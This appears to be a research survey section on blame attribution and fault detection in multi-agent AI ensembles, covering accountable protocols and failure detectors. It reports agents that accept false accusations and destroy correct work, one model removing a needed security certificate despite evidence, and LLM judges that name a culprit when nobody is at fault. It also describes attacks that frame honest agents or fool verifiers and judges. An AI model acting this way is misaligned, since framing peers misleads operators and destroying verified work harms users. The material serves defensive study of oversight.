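Du and Chen describe an attack that works even when every record is genuine. The attacker behaves harmfully only if a particular message from the victim is present. The victim's message is then a cause of the failure, because the failure wouldn't have happened without it.

This attack would defeat the replay method for tracing failures. Suppose that, in the museum example, the Searcher correctly reports prices of €12 and €18. The Analyst subtracts wrongly whenever the message has the Searcher's usual wording, and correctly otherwise. If an operator who suspects the Searcher rewords its message, the run succeeds. The Searcher's step is then the earliest one whose correction saves the run, so the Searcher counts as responsible under the definition of the decisive step.

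Du and Chen tested this attack and a variant in 600 simulated incidents. The victim became a full cause of the harm in every incident, but Du and Chen's method never found it at fault. The method finds an agent at fault only if the agent breached a duty set in advance, and it checks for a breach using only the agent's own messages and the information it acted on. The Searcher's duty is to report the page correctly, and it did. Replaying the incident with every agent following its prescribed behavior also shows that the attacker created the victim's role in the failure.

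The zero follows from a proof, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work in practice. The difficult part is writing the duties, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for advice or open-ended writing. The choice of duties also matters a great deal. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

### Safe members that look guilty without an attack

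Operators can also blame a safe member that nobody has framed, and honest specialists are especially at risk. *When Latent Agents Lie* tested groups in which each specialist had a different part of the evidence and one argued for a wrong answer. A verifier read the specialists' short statements and rejected those it judged untrustworthy.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious specialists (65) | 33 | 32 |
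| Honest specialists (188) | 89 | 99 |

Only 27% of the rejected specialists were malicious, compared with 26% expected from rejecting them at random. With the verifier, the share of correct answers fell from 23.1% to 20.0%. Losing an honest specialist can lower accuracy substantially in this kind of task. In a test without attackers, removing one particular specialist made 10 of the group's 21 correct answers wrong.

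A better check would give the verifier the evidence behind each statement. The operator could also give each piece of evidence to two members, so that at least one other member can check a specialist's claim. This takes more resources and fails if both members are unsafe.

Judges also tend to blame someone even when nobody is at fault. Du and Chen gave language-model judges simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, and the judges named a culprit in every run, although the prompt allowed them to answer "none". An attacker could exploit this by causing failures that look like accidents, which the judge may then blame on a safe model.

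### Proof that a member broke the rules

Researchers in distributed computing have long studied how to suspect faulty machines without accusing working ones. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes detectors of crashed computers by their completeness, which is whether they eventually suspect the crashed computers, and their accuracy, which is whether they avoid suspecting working ones. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that a detector that suspects everybody is complete. Similarly, a rule that names every ensemble member as unsafe has perfect recall.

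No detector can guarantee accuracy if messages may take any length of time, because a slow computer looks the same as a crashed one. Even so, Chandra and Toueg proved that computers can reach agreement with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes. They can do so if most computers work and the detector eventually flags every crashed computer permanently and stops flagging at least one working computer for good. A flagged computer stays in the group, so a mistake mainly causes delay. This supports using reversible measures, such as lowering a member's weight, when the evidence is uncertain.

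Byzantine computers can make some failure detectors suspect working computers. These detectors suspect a computer if the others complete a certain number of message exchanges before it completes one. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) describes how a Byzantine computer can acknowledge messages before they arrive. Its exchanges then seem very fast, and honest computers seem to have failed. F-RCS is vulnerable for the same reason, because it judges members by comparing them with each other. Attackers can change the result for a safe member by changing their own reports.

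Accountable protocols require proof of guilt instead of relying on comparisons. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) defines this proof as a set of messages that could not occur if the accused had followed the protocol. Suppose nine computers vote, a decision needs six signed votes, and two conflicting decisions each get six. Any two groups of six out of nine share at least three members, so at least three computers signed both decisions. If the rules forbid this, their signatures prove their guilt, and nobody can frame a computer that signed only once. For accountable consensus, *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) requires the honest computers to eventually identify at least a third of the group as faulty after such a conflict.

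Some protocols can't provide this proof. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (2021) shows this for an agreement protocol from the Algorand blockchain by constructing two situations with different culprits. A similar argument applies to reported probabilities. An operator could see 0.02, 0.01, 0.015, 0.001 and 0.001 either because the last two members are lying or because every member is truthful and the first is unsafe. No rule that uses only these numbers can be right in both situations.

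PeerReview (Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel, 2007) extends this kind of proof to programs that always behave the same way on the same inputs. Each computer keeps a signed log of its messages, and others replay the log on a reference copy of the program. A mismatch proves a fault, and the log of a correctly working computer can disprove a false accusation. A model in an ensemble can be checked the same way, by recomputing its output from known weights and a known random seed, with some tolerance for numerical noise.

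Proof of this kind can show that a member lied about its probabilities, signed two contradictory reports or ran a different model from the one it registered. But proving that a member gave a harmful answer doesn't prove that it is unsafe, since a safe model may occasionally give the same answer. Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. An operator can therefore exclude members automatically for provable violations, but needs statistical evidence to exclude them for unsafe outputs and has to accept that some identifications will be wrong.

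### What false accusations do to safe agents

An accusation can do harm even if the operator never excludes a model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks to study what agents do when someone wrongly blames their work for a problem.

1. The agent starts with correct work, which it either inherited or completed and checked itself.
2. A message, a file or the agent's own notes wrongly suggest that this work caused a problem, without saying how to fix it.
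3. The agent can find evidence that supports the work, but the facts that would settle the question are out of reach.
4. The researchers test whether the work still functions after the agent responds.

The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The table shows how often six of the models accepted at least some of the blame and how often they damaged the work.

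| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, someone blamed a correct security certificate for a connection problem. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even after identifying that the website needed it and that no replacement existed. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence supporting the work and then damaged the work. These made up more than half of the runs in which it did any damage.

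In an ensemble, an accusation can therefore create the evidence that seems to confirm it. An attacker could blame a safe agent for a fault, and if the agent responded by breaking its own correct work, an honest evaluator would find the damage. Defenses that question suspects or ask them to rewrite their messages could also lead safe agents to break correct work. Mao and colleagues tested agents working on their own tasks, so how often this would happen in an ensemble is unknown.

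A confession is also weak evidence. Qwen-3.5-9B accepts 68.7% of false accusations, so even if every guilty agent confessed, a confession from this model would multiply the odds of its guilt by only about 1.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, the factor would be 28, but a deliberately unsafe agent has little reason to confess.

Mao and colleagues tested three simple rules on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, and each prevented most of the damage. Without a rule, the two models together damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. Telling the agent to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action reduced it to 11.9%. Applying the block only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

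However, every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. Before using such a rule in an ensemble, an operator should also test it with justified accusations, to check that agents still correct their real mistakes.
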